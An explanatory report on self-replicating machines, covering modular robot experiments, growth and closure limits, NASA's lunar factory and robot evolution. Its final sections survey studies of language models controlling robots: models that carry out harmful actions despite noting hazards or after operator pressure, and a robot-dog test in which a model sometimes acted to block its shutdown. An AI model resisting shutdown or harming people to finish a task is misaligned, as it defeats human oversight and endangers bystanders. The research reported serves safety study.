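Folding into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. The tail of the diamond swings freely from a single joint, and the operator had to learn to balance it. The team adjusted the track over 37 attempts, changing the position and tilt of the obstacle and flattening the carpet. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

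To find out how much of this could happen by chance, the team ran 2,000 simulations in which links started in random positions and moved at random for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of runs, partly because the team had matched the starting positions to the physical test. A triangle and a star existed at the same time in only 9.2% of runs, so most of the diamonds formed by some other route. No run produced a tetrahedron.

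Wyder and colleagues argue that more runs would eventually have produced one, since an operator had managed it, and conclude that Truss Links could grow even if they acted randomly. They are probably right in the sense that the chance is above zero, but zero successes in 2,000 runs are compatible with a rate of about one in 670 or one in a billion. The simulations are better evidence of how much the operator contributed.

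The repair experiments were more practical. A Truss Link whose battery runs low contracts completely, which withdraws its magnets and makes it let go. In the test, a ratchet tetrahedron attached itself to a spare link. The link it used as a walking stick then shut down this way, dropped off and rolled clear down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position, lifted the spare and walked on with it. It needed the slope to pick up the spare.

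Robots also recovered after falling off a 30-centimetre ledge and coming apart. One diamond broke into a triangle and a star, which took several minutes of manoeuvring to rejoin. Other attempts failed, and in some of them links were flung down the ramp. The drop was too low to damage the links, so these tests covered only broken connections.

In the experiment that came closest to reproduction, a ratchet tetrahedron sat on a platform above a narrow slot. It used its walking stick as a crane to lift the point where a star and a triangle met, and the star's loose links shuffled across until they closed the pyramid. Once the team had settled on a layout, three of ten attempts succeeded. The helper had seven links and the new robot had only six, so the new robot would have needed to find a seventh link to use as a walking stick before it could help build another.

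The paper's subtitle refers to machines that grow "by consuming other machines", which sounds more alarming than the experiments were. To consume something here means to attach it, and the Truss Links absorbed only other Truss Links. (DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, helped to fund the work, and the US Army Research Laboratory helped to fund MIT's 2022 robots.)

### Successors since late 2025

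In *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Kyaw and colleagues (2025) designed MIT's next robot, MILAbot, so that one robot could eventually assemble more, using soldered joints like those of 2024. They did not test this and worked on building faster instead. MILAbot carries blocks of up to 16 voxels each, so it built a cube in four placements where earlier systems would have needed 64. Two of the robots built a small bench, and two people sat on it.

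These systems depend heavily on their material. MILAbot, for example, drops a block roughly into position, steps forward and stamps on it until it snaps into place. The block's shape corrects errors of up to about half the width of a voxel, so the robot can be cheap, flexible and nearly blind. In simulations of larger teams, adding robots shortened the work, but less than proportionally, because each robot first had to build its own staircase.

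At Columbia, the robot that gathered loose modules and released a second robot in 2026 came much closer to reproduction than the Truss Links had. Zhang and colleagues call the process budding, and they define a score that separates it from simply splitting in two. Let $O$ be the parent's original $n$ modules and $E$ the $n$ modules it collects. After separation, let $V_p$ be the modules in the parent and $V_o$ those in the offspring. The score is

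$$\sigma = \frac{|V_p \cap O| + |V_o \cap E|}{2n}$$

In both demonstrations $\sigma$ was 1, meaning that the parent kept all of its own modules and the offspring consisted entirely of new ones. If the old and new modules had been evenly mixed between the two robots, $\sigma$ would have been 0.5.

Unlike Cornell's 2005 tower, the new robot needed a human operator, and in that respect it was less advanced. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new robot had to reach modules scattered around it, while Cornell's cubes were supplied at fixed points. The operator also had to judge by eye whether each module had docked, with no sensor to confirm it. Zhang and colleagues are now working on sensor-guided control, repeated trials and a test of whether an offspring can reproduce.

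Northwestern's legged metamachines, also from 2026, are better at moving on their own. They crossed gravel, mud and tree roots without human intervention, and in simulation they kept going after losing whole limbs. But Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* reports that an AI designed the bodies and people assembled them. A metamachine that loses a leg adapts its gait but doesn't fetch a replacement the way the Truss Link robot did.

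### How the systems compare

| System | Feedstock | Who supplies it | Who or what controls the machine | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes (2005) | Identical motorised cubes | People, at two feeding points | Programs stored in the cubes | A tower of four cubes |
| MIT assembler (2024) | Finished grippers, wrists and elbows | A person, one module at a time | A central computer | A robot of eight modules |
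| MILAbot (2025) | Printed plastic blocks | A separate feeding point for each robot | A central computer | Nothing yet; it builds structures |
| Columbia Truss Links (2025) | Bar-shaped robot modules | People, who place them on the track | A person at a keyboard | No full copy; one robot helped to form a smaller one |
| Columbia budding robot (2026) | Folding robot modules | People, who leave them nearby | A person at a computer | A robot of three or five modules |

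None of these machines carries out von Neumann's full cycle, because none copies a description of itself into its offspring. Cornell's cubes came with the instructions installed, so the tower could have carried on until it ran out of cubes. MIT's instructions were on a central computer, and at Columbia the operator supplied much of the plan, which makes these newer robots easy to stop. If the computer shuts down or the operator leaves, reproduction ends even when plenty of modules remain.

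The feedstock also explains why nobody has merged these robots with the ones that build from rubble. HEAP has to scan every irregular stone, whereas MIT's assemblers can be simple because their blocks are precise and correct the robots' mistakes, which lumps of concrete don't do. A robot that did both jobs would need something like HEAP's perception and strength, which would make it far harder to copy than a stack of eight modules.

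General-purpose robots with dexterous hands might make special modules unnecessary. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the California robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that a robot will be able to assemble other robots of its kind in less than two years. He argues that AI can already plan long tasks, so once a robot can perform the individual movements reliably, it will be able to string them together. OpenAI's language model Astra offers some support for this. It was not designed to act in the physical world, but it taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when given control of a robotic arm.

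The weak point of Gajewski's forecast is reliability, and Gajewski also has a commercial interest in it, having a robotics company to build. Hindustan Times notes that it is much easier to make a robot do a task once than hundreds of times a day for years. Assembling a humanoid takes many tasks, and a single loose connector could leave the new robot unable to stand. If Gajewski is right, though, a robot could build others from the motors, bearings and circuit boards that factories already buy in bulk. The number it could make would then depend on the supply of these parts, which is far larger than the supply of laboratory modules.

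## How fast self-replicating machines could multiply

Robots could multiply much faster if they made most of their own parts instead of buying them, but having to buy even a small share would slow their growth surprisingly soon.

### Doubling and the import limit

Suppose every machine builds copies of itself, and the copies do the same. The population then doubles at regular intervals. Starting from $N_0$ machines with a doubling time of $T$, the number after a time $t$ is

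$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

Ten machines that double every six months become 20 after half a year, 40 after a year and 10,240 after five years.

The formula assumes that the machines never run short of anything. If their closure, $c$, is below 100%, they can make only that share of a copy's mass from local material and have to import the rest. A copy of mass $m$ then needs imports of $(1-c)m$. When $S$ tonnes of imported parts arrive each month, the number of copies the machines can finish in a month is at most

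$$\frac{S}{(1-c)\,m}$$

Here is an invented example. Ten 12-tonne machines have a doubling time of six months and a closure of 95%, and six tonnes of imported parts arrive each month. Each copy needs 0.6 tonnes of imports, so the shipments are enough for ten copies a month. At first this is far more than the machines can use. A population of $N$ machines that doubles every $T$ months adds $N \ln 2 / T$ machines a month, which is about 1.2 when $N$ is ten. The additions reach ten a month when

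$$N = \frac{10 \times 6}{\ln 2} \approx 87$$

This happens after about 19 months. From then on the population grows by ten a month, no matter how many machines are available to build more. After five years there are about 500 machines instead of 10,240.

Changing only the closure in this example gives the following results:

| Closure | Imports per copy | Most copies per month | Limit binds after | Machines after five years |
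|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6 tonnes | 1.7 | 3 months | 110 |
| 90% | 1.2 tonnes | 5 | 13 months | 280 |
| 95% | 0.6 tonnes | 10 | 19 months | 500 |
| 99% | 0.12 tonnes | 50 | 33 months | 1,800 |
| 100% | None | No limit | Never | 10,240 |

Faster machines would make little difference. If the machines at 95% closure doubled every three months instead of six, they would reach the limit sooner and number about 580 after five years. Stockpiling parts would help somewhat more. The machines use only part of each shipment in the early months, so an owner who stored the surplus could keep the doubling going for about 30 months, to roughly 300 machines. After that, growth would fall back to ten a month. If machines wear out after ten years on average, a supply of ten new ones a month can never sustain more than 1,200.

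Closure by mass can be misleading, because the scarcest part sets the limit. If each copy needs one control computer and four computers arrive a month, the machines can finish four copies a month, whatever else is in the shipment. Computers weigh very little, so a machine could have a closure of 99% and still depend entirely on a chip plant on another continent. (This is also why withholding a few parts is an attractive safeguard.)

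### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which came out of a 1980 summer study, contains the most ambitious attempt to design a machine with full closure. It proposes landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract the elements, and other machines would cast and laser-cut them into parts for robots to assemble. The factory would cover a disc 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar cells supplying 1.7 megawatts.

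The study assumed the two numbers that matter most for growth, the mass and the replication time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the team chose 100 tons because NASA could plausibly launch that much, because many subsystems would not scale down neatly below that size, and because earlier studies had used similar figures. The team assumed a replication time of one year for much the same reasons. The study's growth tables are calculated from these assumptions, so they can't confirm them.

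If each factory builds its own replica, there are 512 factories after ten working years, the first of which goes on setting up the seed. The study also considers a faster rule, in which all the existing factories work together on the next one. With $N$ factories at work, the next takes only $1/N$ of a year, so the time needed to reach $N$ factories is

$$T = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

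Here $T$ is elapsed time in working years, not the doubling time. The population then grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of twofold, reaching 12,367 factories after ten years.

NASA's most striking projections depend on the faster rule. They show output reaching about a million tons a year after ten years and roughly four billion after 18, which the study compares to the entire industrial output of humanity. With ordinary doubling, output after 18 years would be 13 million tons. The tables also count each working year as two calendar years, presumably because solar cells produce nothing during the lunar night, so "ten years" means 20 calendar years.

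Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a closure of 90% to 96% was attainable. The remaining 4% to 10% consisted of "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. The NASA team aimed for 100% and included a seven-ton plant for making chips. That plant is probably the most outdated part of the design, because chip factories have become vastly larger and more complicated since 1980.

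Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated what the last few per cent would cost in raw material. For each chemical element $n$, they defined an extraction ratio,

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

where $O_n$ is the element's share of the finished product, $I_n$ is its share of the soil, and $E_n$ is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to recover. The ratio gives the tonnes of soil needed per tonne of product. The element with the highest ratio determines how much soil the factory must process in total.

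A factory could extract more than 90% by mass of the elements it needed from 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of product. Extracting all of them would take 45 tonnes for a design that used only 18 elements, and 2,984 tonnes for one that used 84, as American industry did. A 100-tonne factory of the second kind would have to process nearly 300,000 tonnes of soil. Freitas and Zachary concluded that importing the last 5% to 10% might well be cheaper.

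These figures cover only chemical elements, and a factory can have all the right elements and still be unable to make a ball bearing. Every machine added to fill such a gap has parts of its own, which may need further machines. According to NASA, the list of parts eventually stops growing only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. Human industry as a whole meets this condition, since it makes all its own machines, but NASA could not determine how small a self-sufficient set of machines might be.

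Later designers have been more modest. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms using current and near-term technology. They estimate that it could replicate 70% of its own mass, and it would carry a supply of microchips from Earth. In the invented example, at 70% closure, the limit on imports began to constrain growth after three months.

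### Lackner and Wendt's desert machines

In the 1990s the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a similar system on Earth, made up of many small robots they called auxons. Bass describes how it would work in *Robot, Build Thyself*. Digging robots scrape an inch of soil off the desert floor, and others carry it along ceramic tracks to electric furnaces. Production robots turn the resulting metals and silicon into machine parts and solar panels, and assembly robots fit them into place.

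The furnaces were the most carefully worked-out part. Silicon, heated with the soil, strips the oxygen from iron, magnesium and other metals and turns into quartz. Carbon then strips the oxygen from the quartz, which frees the silicon for another round. After an initial supply of silicon and carbon, the colony would need only soil, air, water and sunlight, so its closure would be 100%. The process needs temperatures of up to 4,000°F (about 2,200°C). That is too expensive for ordinary industry, but a colony that built its own solar panels would have energy to spare.

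Lackner and Wendt found that companies had already used heat to extract each of the main metals in this way, so the chemistry is credible. They did not design the robots. According to Bass, they saw no conceptual difficulty in shaping metal and silicon into machine parts and computer chips, but the practical difficulty is enormous, and most claims of full closure fail because of it.

The colony was supposed to start at the size of an American football field and double every six months. At that rate, it would need about 32 doublings, or 16 years, to cover North America, rather than the ten years Bass gives. In ten years it would double 20 times and cover about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Delaware. To stop unwanted growth, Lackner proposed a radio signal that would shut down the solar panels.

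*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives each auxon a mass of about 20 kilograms and a replication time of about 140 days. It reports that the auxons and NASA's factory both roughly fit a trend in which replication time rises with the fourth root of mass, so a machine 16 times as heavy takes twice as long to copy itself. On that trend, a 12-tonne machine would take seven months to copy itself if scaled from NASA's factory, and nearly two years if scaled from the auxons. The six months in the invented example is therefore on the fast side, although the trend is weak evidence because nobody has built the machines it is based on.

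### What rubble could supply

Rubble has one advantage over desert soil. The steel bars in demolished concrete are already metal, so a machine could melt them down without first stripping out the oxygen. Reinforced concrete is typically around 4% steel by weight. If steel made up 95% of a machine, and the machine recovered 93% of the steel in the rubble (the recovery rate that Freitas and Zachary assumed for lunar soil), the extraction ratio would be

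$$R = \frac{0.95}{0.93 \times 0.04} \approx 26$$

A 12-tonne copy would then take about 300 tonnes of rubble. A ruined city district could supply that many times over.

Rubble could provide structural parts such as a frame, a digging arm and a counterweight, but few usable motors, chips, seals or batteries. If an electric excavator's battery weighed 1.5 tonnes, importing the battery alone would limit a 12-tonne machine's closure to 87.5%, and six tonnes of imports a month would allow at most four copies a month. Salvaged cable contains copper for motor windings, but a machine would have to strip it, melt it, draw it into fine wire and insulate it. Hydraulic seals need the right rubber, made to close tolerances. A closure of 95% is probably too high an estimate for any machine that relies on rubble for its materials.

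Melting and shaping steel also takes a furnace, moulds and machine tools. The machines must copy these too if their population is to keep doubling. The replicating unit is then a whole workshop, which is heavier than one excavator and takes longer to build.

Finding enough material would become harder as well. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a geometrical limit on replicators that sit side by side on a flat surface. Square units can double for only four generations before neighbours hem in the ones in the middle. After that, only the units at the edge can replicate, and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. NASA answered that a factory could carry material in from outside. Excavators can drive, so they would not be hemmed in as quickly, but they would have to haul rubble farther once they had used up what was nearby.

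### Robots building robots

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model ordinary manufacturing, which people organise, separately from a hypothetical process in which humanoid robots help to produce more humanoids. The second process feeds on itself only if

$$\frac{r}{\delta}\, e^{Ka} > 1$$

where $r$ is the rate at which each robot produces new ones, $\delta$ is the rate at which robots wear out or retire, $a$ is the number of robots in billions, and $K$ describes how a robot's productivity changes as the population grows. While robots are few, the exponential term is close to 1. The condition then simply means that a robot must produce more than one other robot during its working life. A robot that lasts five years would have to account for more than a fifth of a new robot each year, after subtracting the work that people and other machines did.

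Nobody has the data to estimate $r$. Zaccone and colleagues describe a deliberately extreme scenario in which humanoid robots become as numerous as people by 2050, but they present it as a stress test of the model, not a forecast.

More is known about ordinary robot production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn that this pace comes from a tiny base and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots, at 81,000, was doubling every ten months, which they consider a more reliable trend.

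Denain and Rivière also think the part most likely to run out is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and the world makes about three million and two million of these a year. Each supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any reducers. Suppliers can expand, but new robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

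These estimates mostly leave out robots building robots, because robots currently do only part of that work. The idea is old; Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open a plant in 1980 where robots would make other robots with about 100 supervisors. Robotic arms now help to manufacture robots, yet Denain and Rivière find that output of arms takes about eight years to double. Weak demand may explain much of this slow growth, but it still shows that robots can help to make robots for decades without setting off runaway growth.

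Newer plants still need many workers. RoboFab, where the American company Agility makes humanoid robots, produces an estimated 150 to 500 a year. Its target is 10,000 a year, with a planned staff of 500. At UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, people still do part of the assembly. Even if such a plant ran without staff, its closure would be close to zero if it still bought its motors, gearboxes and batteries.

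Growth could be much faster if machines also did the suppliers' work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes AI that can do any work a person can do. Using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Even with construction delays, output would double in well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

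Binder expects a slower start, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production in the model rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the robot population could double in a matter of months. It bases this on return on investment, since the sooner a robot earns back its price, the sooner its earnings can buy another. Binder similarly calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But building more robots also requires expanding the mines, power stations and factories behind them, which Binder includes in his separate estimate of a yearly doubling. Each robot's earnings would probably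 also fall as robots became common and their labour became cheap. The method behind Binder's yearly estimate is therefore a better guide to sustained growth than payback time, although he thinks the estimate understates growth because it assumes factories laid out for human workers.

Neither estimate is much help in predicting how fast a group of machines could multiply while working alone in the ruins of a city. Binder's economy has full closure because it contains every industry, from mining to chip-making. The whole industrial system doubles in a year, and an excavator cut off from it would lose most of the advantage.

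### Gray goo and blackmail

The best-known fear about replicators concerns machines too small to see. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario he called "gray goo". By 2004 he regretted the term and argued that free-roaming replicators were unnecessary, because small, stationary factories could make the same products more safely. He considered ordinary weapons a greater danger, since they would be easier to build and attract more investment.

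In 2000, Freitas worked out what would constrain gray goo. The replicators would need energy and the right chemical elements, and there would be a limit to how fast they could spread. They would also give off heat, so the faster they multiplied, the easier they would be to detect.

Large machines would multiply far more slowly than a replicator Drexler used as an illustration, which copies itself in a thousand seconds and has 68 billion descendants after ten hours. Machines that doubled every six months would need 18 years for the same number of doublings, even if they never ran out of parts.

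Freitas's point about energy does apply here. NASA's factory needed 1.7 megawatts to produce 100 tons a year. At that rate, making a 12-tonne copy in six months would take about 400 kilowatts of continuous power, or roughly a hectare of solar panels for each machine. Melting scrap steel takes much less energy than refining soil, but a growing population would still need a power supply that people could see from the air and cut off.

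The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, lists five abilities that gray goo would have to combine: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and interpreting its own blueprints, breaking down raw material, and building with the result. An excavator already moves and has a steel body, and a modern computer can easily store blueprints. The two missing abilities are breaking down raw material and turning it into parts, so the obstacle is again closure.

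Drexler's argument that free-roaming replicators are unnecessary applies even more strongly to large machines. A factory could supply a thousand bulldozers sooner than self-replicating machines could. Self-replication would be worth the trouble mainly to someone no manufacturer would supply, and that person would still need a source of chips and batteries.

In the same passage, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology says that gray goo would have almost no military value but could be used for blackmail, because cleaning up an outbreak would be expensive and disruptive. Large replicators would be a weaker threat, since the victim could find and destroy them one at a time. The blackmailer would need a reliable way to stop the machines, because a victim has little reason to pay if they will keep multiplying anyway. A fleet that stops on command is therefore more useful for extortion than a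 runaway one, and it doesn't have to replicate.

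## Whether machines could depart from their purpose unaided

Machines could become harmful in two ways without anyone intending it. Self-replicating machines might evolve. Copying errors would produce variants, and those that multiplied fastest would come to outnumber the rest, whether or not they still did useful work. Alternatively, an AI system controlling a robot might carry out its task in a way nobody intended. Evolution would require a large population of self-replicating machines, and no such population exists. Researchers have already recorded AI failures of this kind in laboratories, and a single robot is enough for one to occur.

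### What evolution would require

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, finds that most early writers considered the evolution of ever more intelligent machines inevitable. It isn't, because a population evolves by natural selection only if it meets three conditions:

- Variation: its members differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring share their parents' differences.
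- Differential reproduction: some of these differences affect how many offspring a member has.

A robot designed to build both walls and copies of itself will have more time and material for copies if it happens to stop building walls. If its copies don't build walls either, they will gradually outnumber the robots that do.

The self-copying robots built so far do not meet these conditions. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues point out in *Robot Evolution* (2021) that Cornell's cubes could not evolve, because they made identical copies and had no inheritable specification that could change. Gershenson and Čejková classify machines that can evolve separately, as "evo-replicators". Damage alone does not make a robot capable of evolving, because a Columbia robot with a bent hinge would still build its offspring from new modules with straight hinges.

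A machine with von Neumann's stored description could meet all three conditions, since it would pass any change in the description to its offspring. How often it passed on changes would depend on how carefully it checked its copies.

If the description is $L$ bits long and the machine miscopies each bit with probability $p$, the chance that a copy contains an error is roughly $pL$, provided $pL$ is small. For a hypothetical description of ten billion bits (1.25 gigabytes) and one error per trillion bits, the chance is 1%. Ten machines that multiply to 10,240 make 10,230 copies, so the description would be miscopied about 100 times.

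A checksum would stop nearly all of these. It is a number, $k$ bits long, that the machine calculates from the whole description. The machine calculates it again from the copy and discards the copy if the two numbers differ. A random error has about one chance in $2^k$ of leaving the checksum unchanged, so the chance that a copy passes on an undetected error is about

$$q = \frac{pL}{2^k}$$

With a 32-bit checksum, $q$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{-12}$, so the chance that at least one of the 10,230 copies contains an undetected error is about one in 42 million. Each extra checksum bit halves that chance.

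Large machines would also evolve slowly. Suppose one variant doubles every five months while the others take six, and none of them runs short of parts. The ratio of the variant to the others then doubles every 30 months. If it starts as one machine for every 10,000 others, it needs about 33 years to become as numerous as they are. Bacteria with the same proportional advantage, dividing every 20 minutes instead of 24, would catch up in just over a day.

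A checksum protects only the description. If each machine cuts its gears with a tool that its parent made, a small error in the tool could pass from body to body while the description stayed perfect. Measuring parts against a fixed gauge would catch this. A checksum also doesn't help with a mistake in the original design, because every descendant would inherit it. A design fault is probably a greater danger than mutation. *Evolution of Things* (2011) uses "runaway evolution" to mean uncontrolled population growth, which might come with new and unwanted features, but machines could overrun a place even if they copied themselves perfectly.

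### Whether altered machines would still work

Even an error that got past the checks would usually produce a broken machine. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* recommends a paper by Eric Drexler, who co-founded the institute, on why mechanical systems evolve less readily than biological ones. Drexler argues that the parts of an organism adjust to each other as it grows. An animal born with a longer leg bone also grows longer muscles, nerves and blood vessels, without a separate mutation for each. A machine's parts have fixed dimensions. If a copying error lengthened an excavator's arm by ten centimetres, the hydraulic hoses would no longer reach. A useful change would often need several matching errors at once.

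The best physical test of whether machines can evolve anyway is an experiment by researchers at Cambridge and ETH Zurich. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) used an industrial arm, the "mother robot", to glue motorised cubes and wooden blocks into small robots. A digital "genome" specified each design with one to five genes, one per block. Each gene set the block's type, orientation, attachment point and motor movement.

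The arm put each finished robot in a test area, where a camera measured how far it travelled in a few seconds. The fastest designs went into the next generation unchanged. A computer created the rest by altering genes at random or combining genes from two parents, and it chose faster robots as parents more often.

The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. In every experiment the average speed of the top three robots rose, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, and the highest average was 7.2 centimetres a second.

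The designs rejected in this experiment support Drexler's argument, even though its robots evolved. Before the arm built anything, software discarded designs that would topple, jam or weigh too much for the gripper. It rejected about 19% of the random changes to one-gene designs and 55% of the changes to three-gene designs. An excavator has thousands of parts, so a far larger share of changes would presumably ruin it. The glued robots could evolve because Brodbeck and colleagues had chosen blocks and building steps that would fit together in many combinations. Drexler's argument therefore holds for machines that nobody designed to evolve, but a determined engineer could design machines that do.

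The experiment was far from runaway evolution. The small robots could not build anything, and people took them apart by hand and cleaned off the glue so that the arm could reuse the cubes. In the last experiment, someone also had to hold up designs that would have fallen over during assembly. The researchers selected for speed, whereas selection in the wild would favour whatever helped a machine to multiply.

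Eiben and colleagues think people may well breed robots on purpose, for places such as deep mines, nuclear plants and other planets, where nobody knows in advance which design will work. They call this second-order engineering, because people would design the process that designs the robots and have less control over the result. They think such robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, because large numbers and cooperation could make up for their limited intelligence, as they do for ants and wasps.

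One danger they describe is that robots multiply until they use up local space, energy or materials. Another is that robots become so much more capable than people that they arrange people's lives, perhaps benevolently. The danger closest to construction robots is what they call maladaptation, in which selection rewards whatever gets the task done and ignores the side effects. Their example is robots that dismantle houses to use the stones. If someone bred rubble-stacking robots purely for speed, a design that took stones from the nearest standing wall could well outperform one that used only rubble.

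In 2021, Eiben and colleagues thought the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least partly by themselves would probably arrive within a decade. The method they describe still uses ready-made computers, batteries, sensors and motors, because no 3D printer can make them. Robots would also reproduce only at a central facility, which people could shut down. Staff there could inspect each digital genome and delete a dangerous one before anyone built the robot, an advantage animal breeders don't have. Another risk is that people might grow fond of robots with big eyes or endearing sounds and hesitate to switch them off, so selection could favour those traits.

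Self-replication may be the wrong ability to worry about. The Foresight Institute compares two hypothetical factories that make products from tiny blocks. One makes the blocks from acetylene gas and assembles them. The other buys the blocks ready-made and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. The assembly-only factory could fairly easily copy itself, because it could consist entirely of blocks. The full factory would need about 100 times as much machinery to do the same. Yet a government trying to acquire the technology would much rather have the full factory, because it can make the simpler one but not the reverse. The institute concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

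The argument is convincing about abuse. An army would have much more use for UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, which can't copy itself, than for Columbia's budding robot, which came close to doing so. But the argument goes too far about accidents, because both imaginary factories run on supplies that somebody has to buy. A replicator that found its own materials could keep multiplying after its owner stopped paying. The risk of accidents therefore depends on whether a machine combines self-replication with high closure.

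### When an AI system controls the robot

An AI controller can go wrong even if the robot never mutates or reproduces. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now operate robot arms by examining camera images and issuing commands, without special training.

A year ago, clumsiness was a large part of the problem. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot to deliver butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people using the same controls. One model steered the robot down a staircase and began to avoid stairs only after the team told it that the robot had wheels. Another time, the robot approached some stairs to take a picture as a warning and drove off the edge.

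AI models have become much better at controlling robots. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four tasks with a two-armed robot. It also cites a report that a robot controlled by Astra made unsafe movements that damaged the hardware and eventually halted the tests.

Models have become more skilled without becoming correspondingly more careful. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested what models do when a seemingly harmless instruction would cause harm because of something in the surroundings. In one of the eleven tasks, the robot has to clear away a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Six models tried each task ten times in each of six settings, which ranged from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. Including the comparison tasks, which had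 no hazard or offered a safe way to do the job, there were 11,480 trials.

On the hazardous tasks, the models chose the harmful action in 14% of trials in the chat and 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%, with no clear trend. Two OpenAI models stayed at or below 10%, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled a robot.

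In 73% of the cases where a model took a harmful action, it had pointed out the hazard beforehand. DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and then poured the bleach anyway. When a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Models controlling a robot then complied in 22% of cases, usually after the first mild reassurance, compared with 10% in chat.

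Harmful actions by models controlling a robot fell from 40% to 25% when there was a safe way to do the job. This suggests that some of the harm comes from a drive to finish the task, as with the robots that dismantle houses for their stones.

Experiments with physical robots support the same conclusion, although they are smaller or test something different. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, gave OpenAI's models 36 tasks in simulation, 17 of which were harmless requests that the circumstances made dangerous. GPT-6 Astra caused an unsafe outcome in 12 of the 17 when set to reason briefly, and in 16 when set to reason at length. It never declined or asked for confirmation. The extra reasoning seems to have made it better at finishing tasks but no more cautious.

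Sun and Zhang then ran two of these tasks once each on a real robot arm. In one trial, the robot was asked to wipe an object with a tissue, and it rubbed a bare computer memory module with a visibly wet tissue. In the other, it poured water over the module. This is weaker evidence because the paper gives two versions of the instruction, and one of them was to pour water over the module.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest physical experiment, with 864 trials on a two-armed robot. The instructions were themselves dangerous, though most sounded ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air. Six models refused 72% of the requests in text. When they controlled the robot by directing its grippers, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. Three of the models also controlled the joints directly, and refused in 41% of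 252 trials.

Models went along with the burner task in 174 trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in any of them, although the same models named these dangers when asked in text. Alt's models usually did mention the hazard. The most likely reason for the difference is that many of Alt's tasks revealed the hazard in a written record or a label, while the physical robot's models had to work it out from what they saw.

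In all these experiments the models did more or less what somebody had asked. They failed by being too compliant, and none pursued a goal of its own. The results would apply to a construction machine only if its owner put a language model in charge, and HEAP's stone planner is not a language model. But the hazards resemble the case of the excavator that mistakes an occupied ruin for rubble, where a harmless instruction to clear the site becomes dangerous because people are inside. Alt's findings suggest that a machine might start digging even after detecting and reporting them.

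### Resistance to shutdown

A person can correct most of these failures by stopping the robot, so it matters whether the controller allows that. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room with a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown and carry on. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less frequent but did not eliminate it in simulation.

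There were only ten physical trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. The button also worked through software the model could access, so the result doesn't apply to a switch that cuts the power.

Researchers disagree about why the models resisted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier, software-only version of Palisade's test. They concluded that the model treated finishing its task as the main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle, and was not trying to preserve itself. The resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

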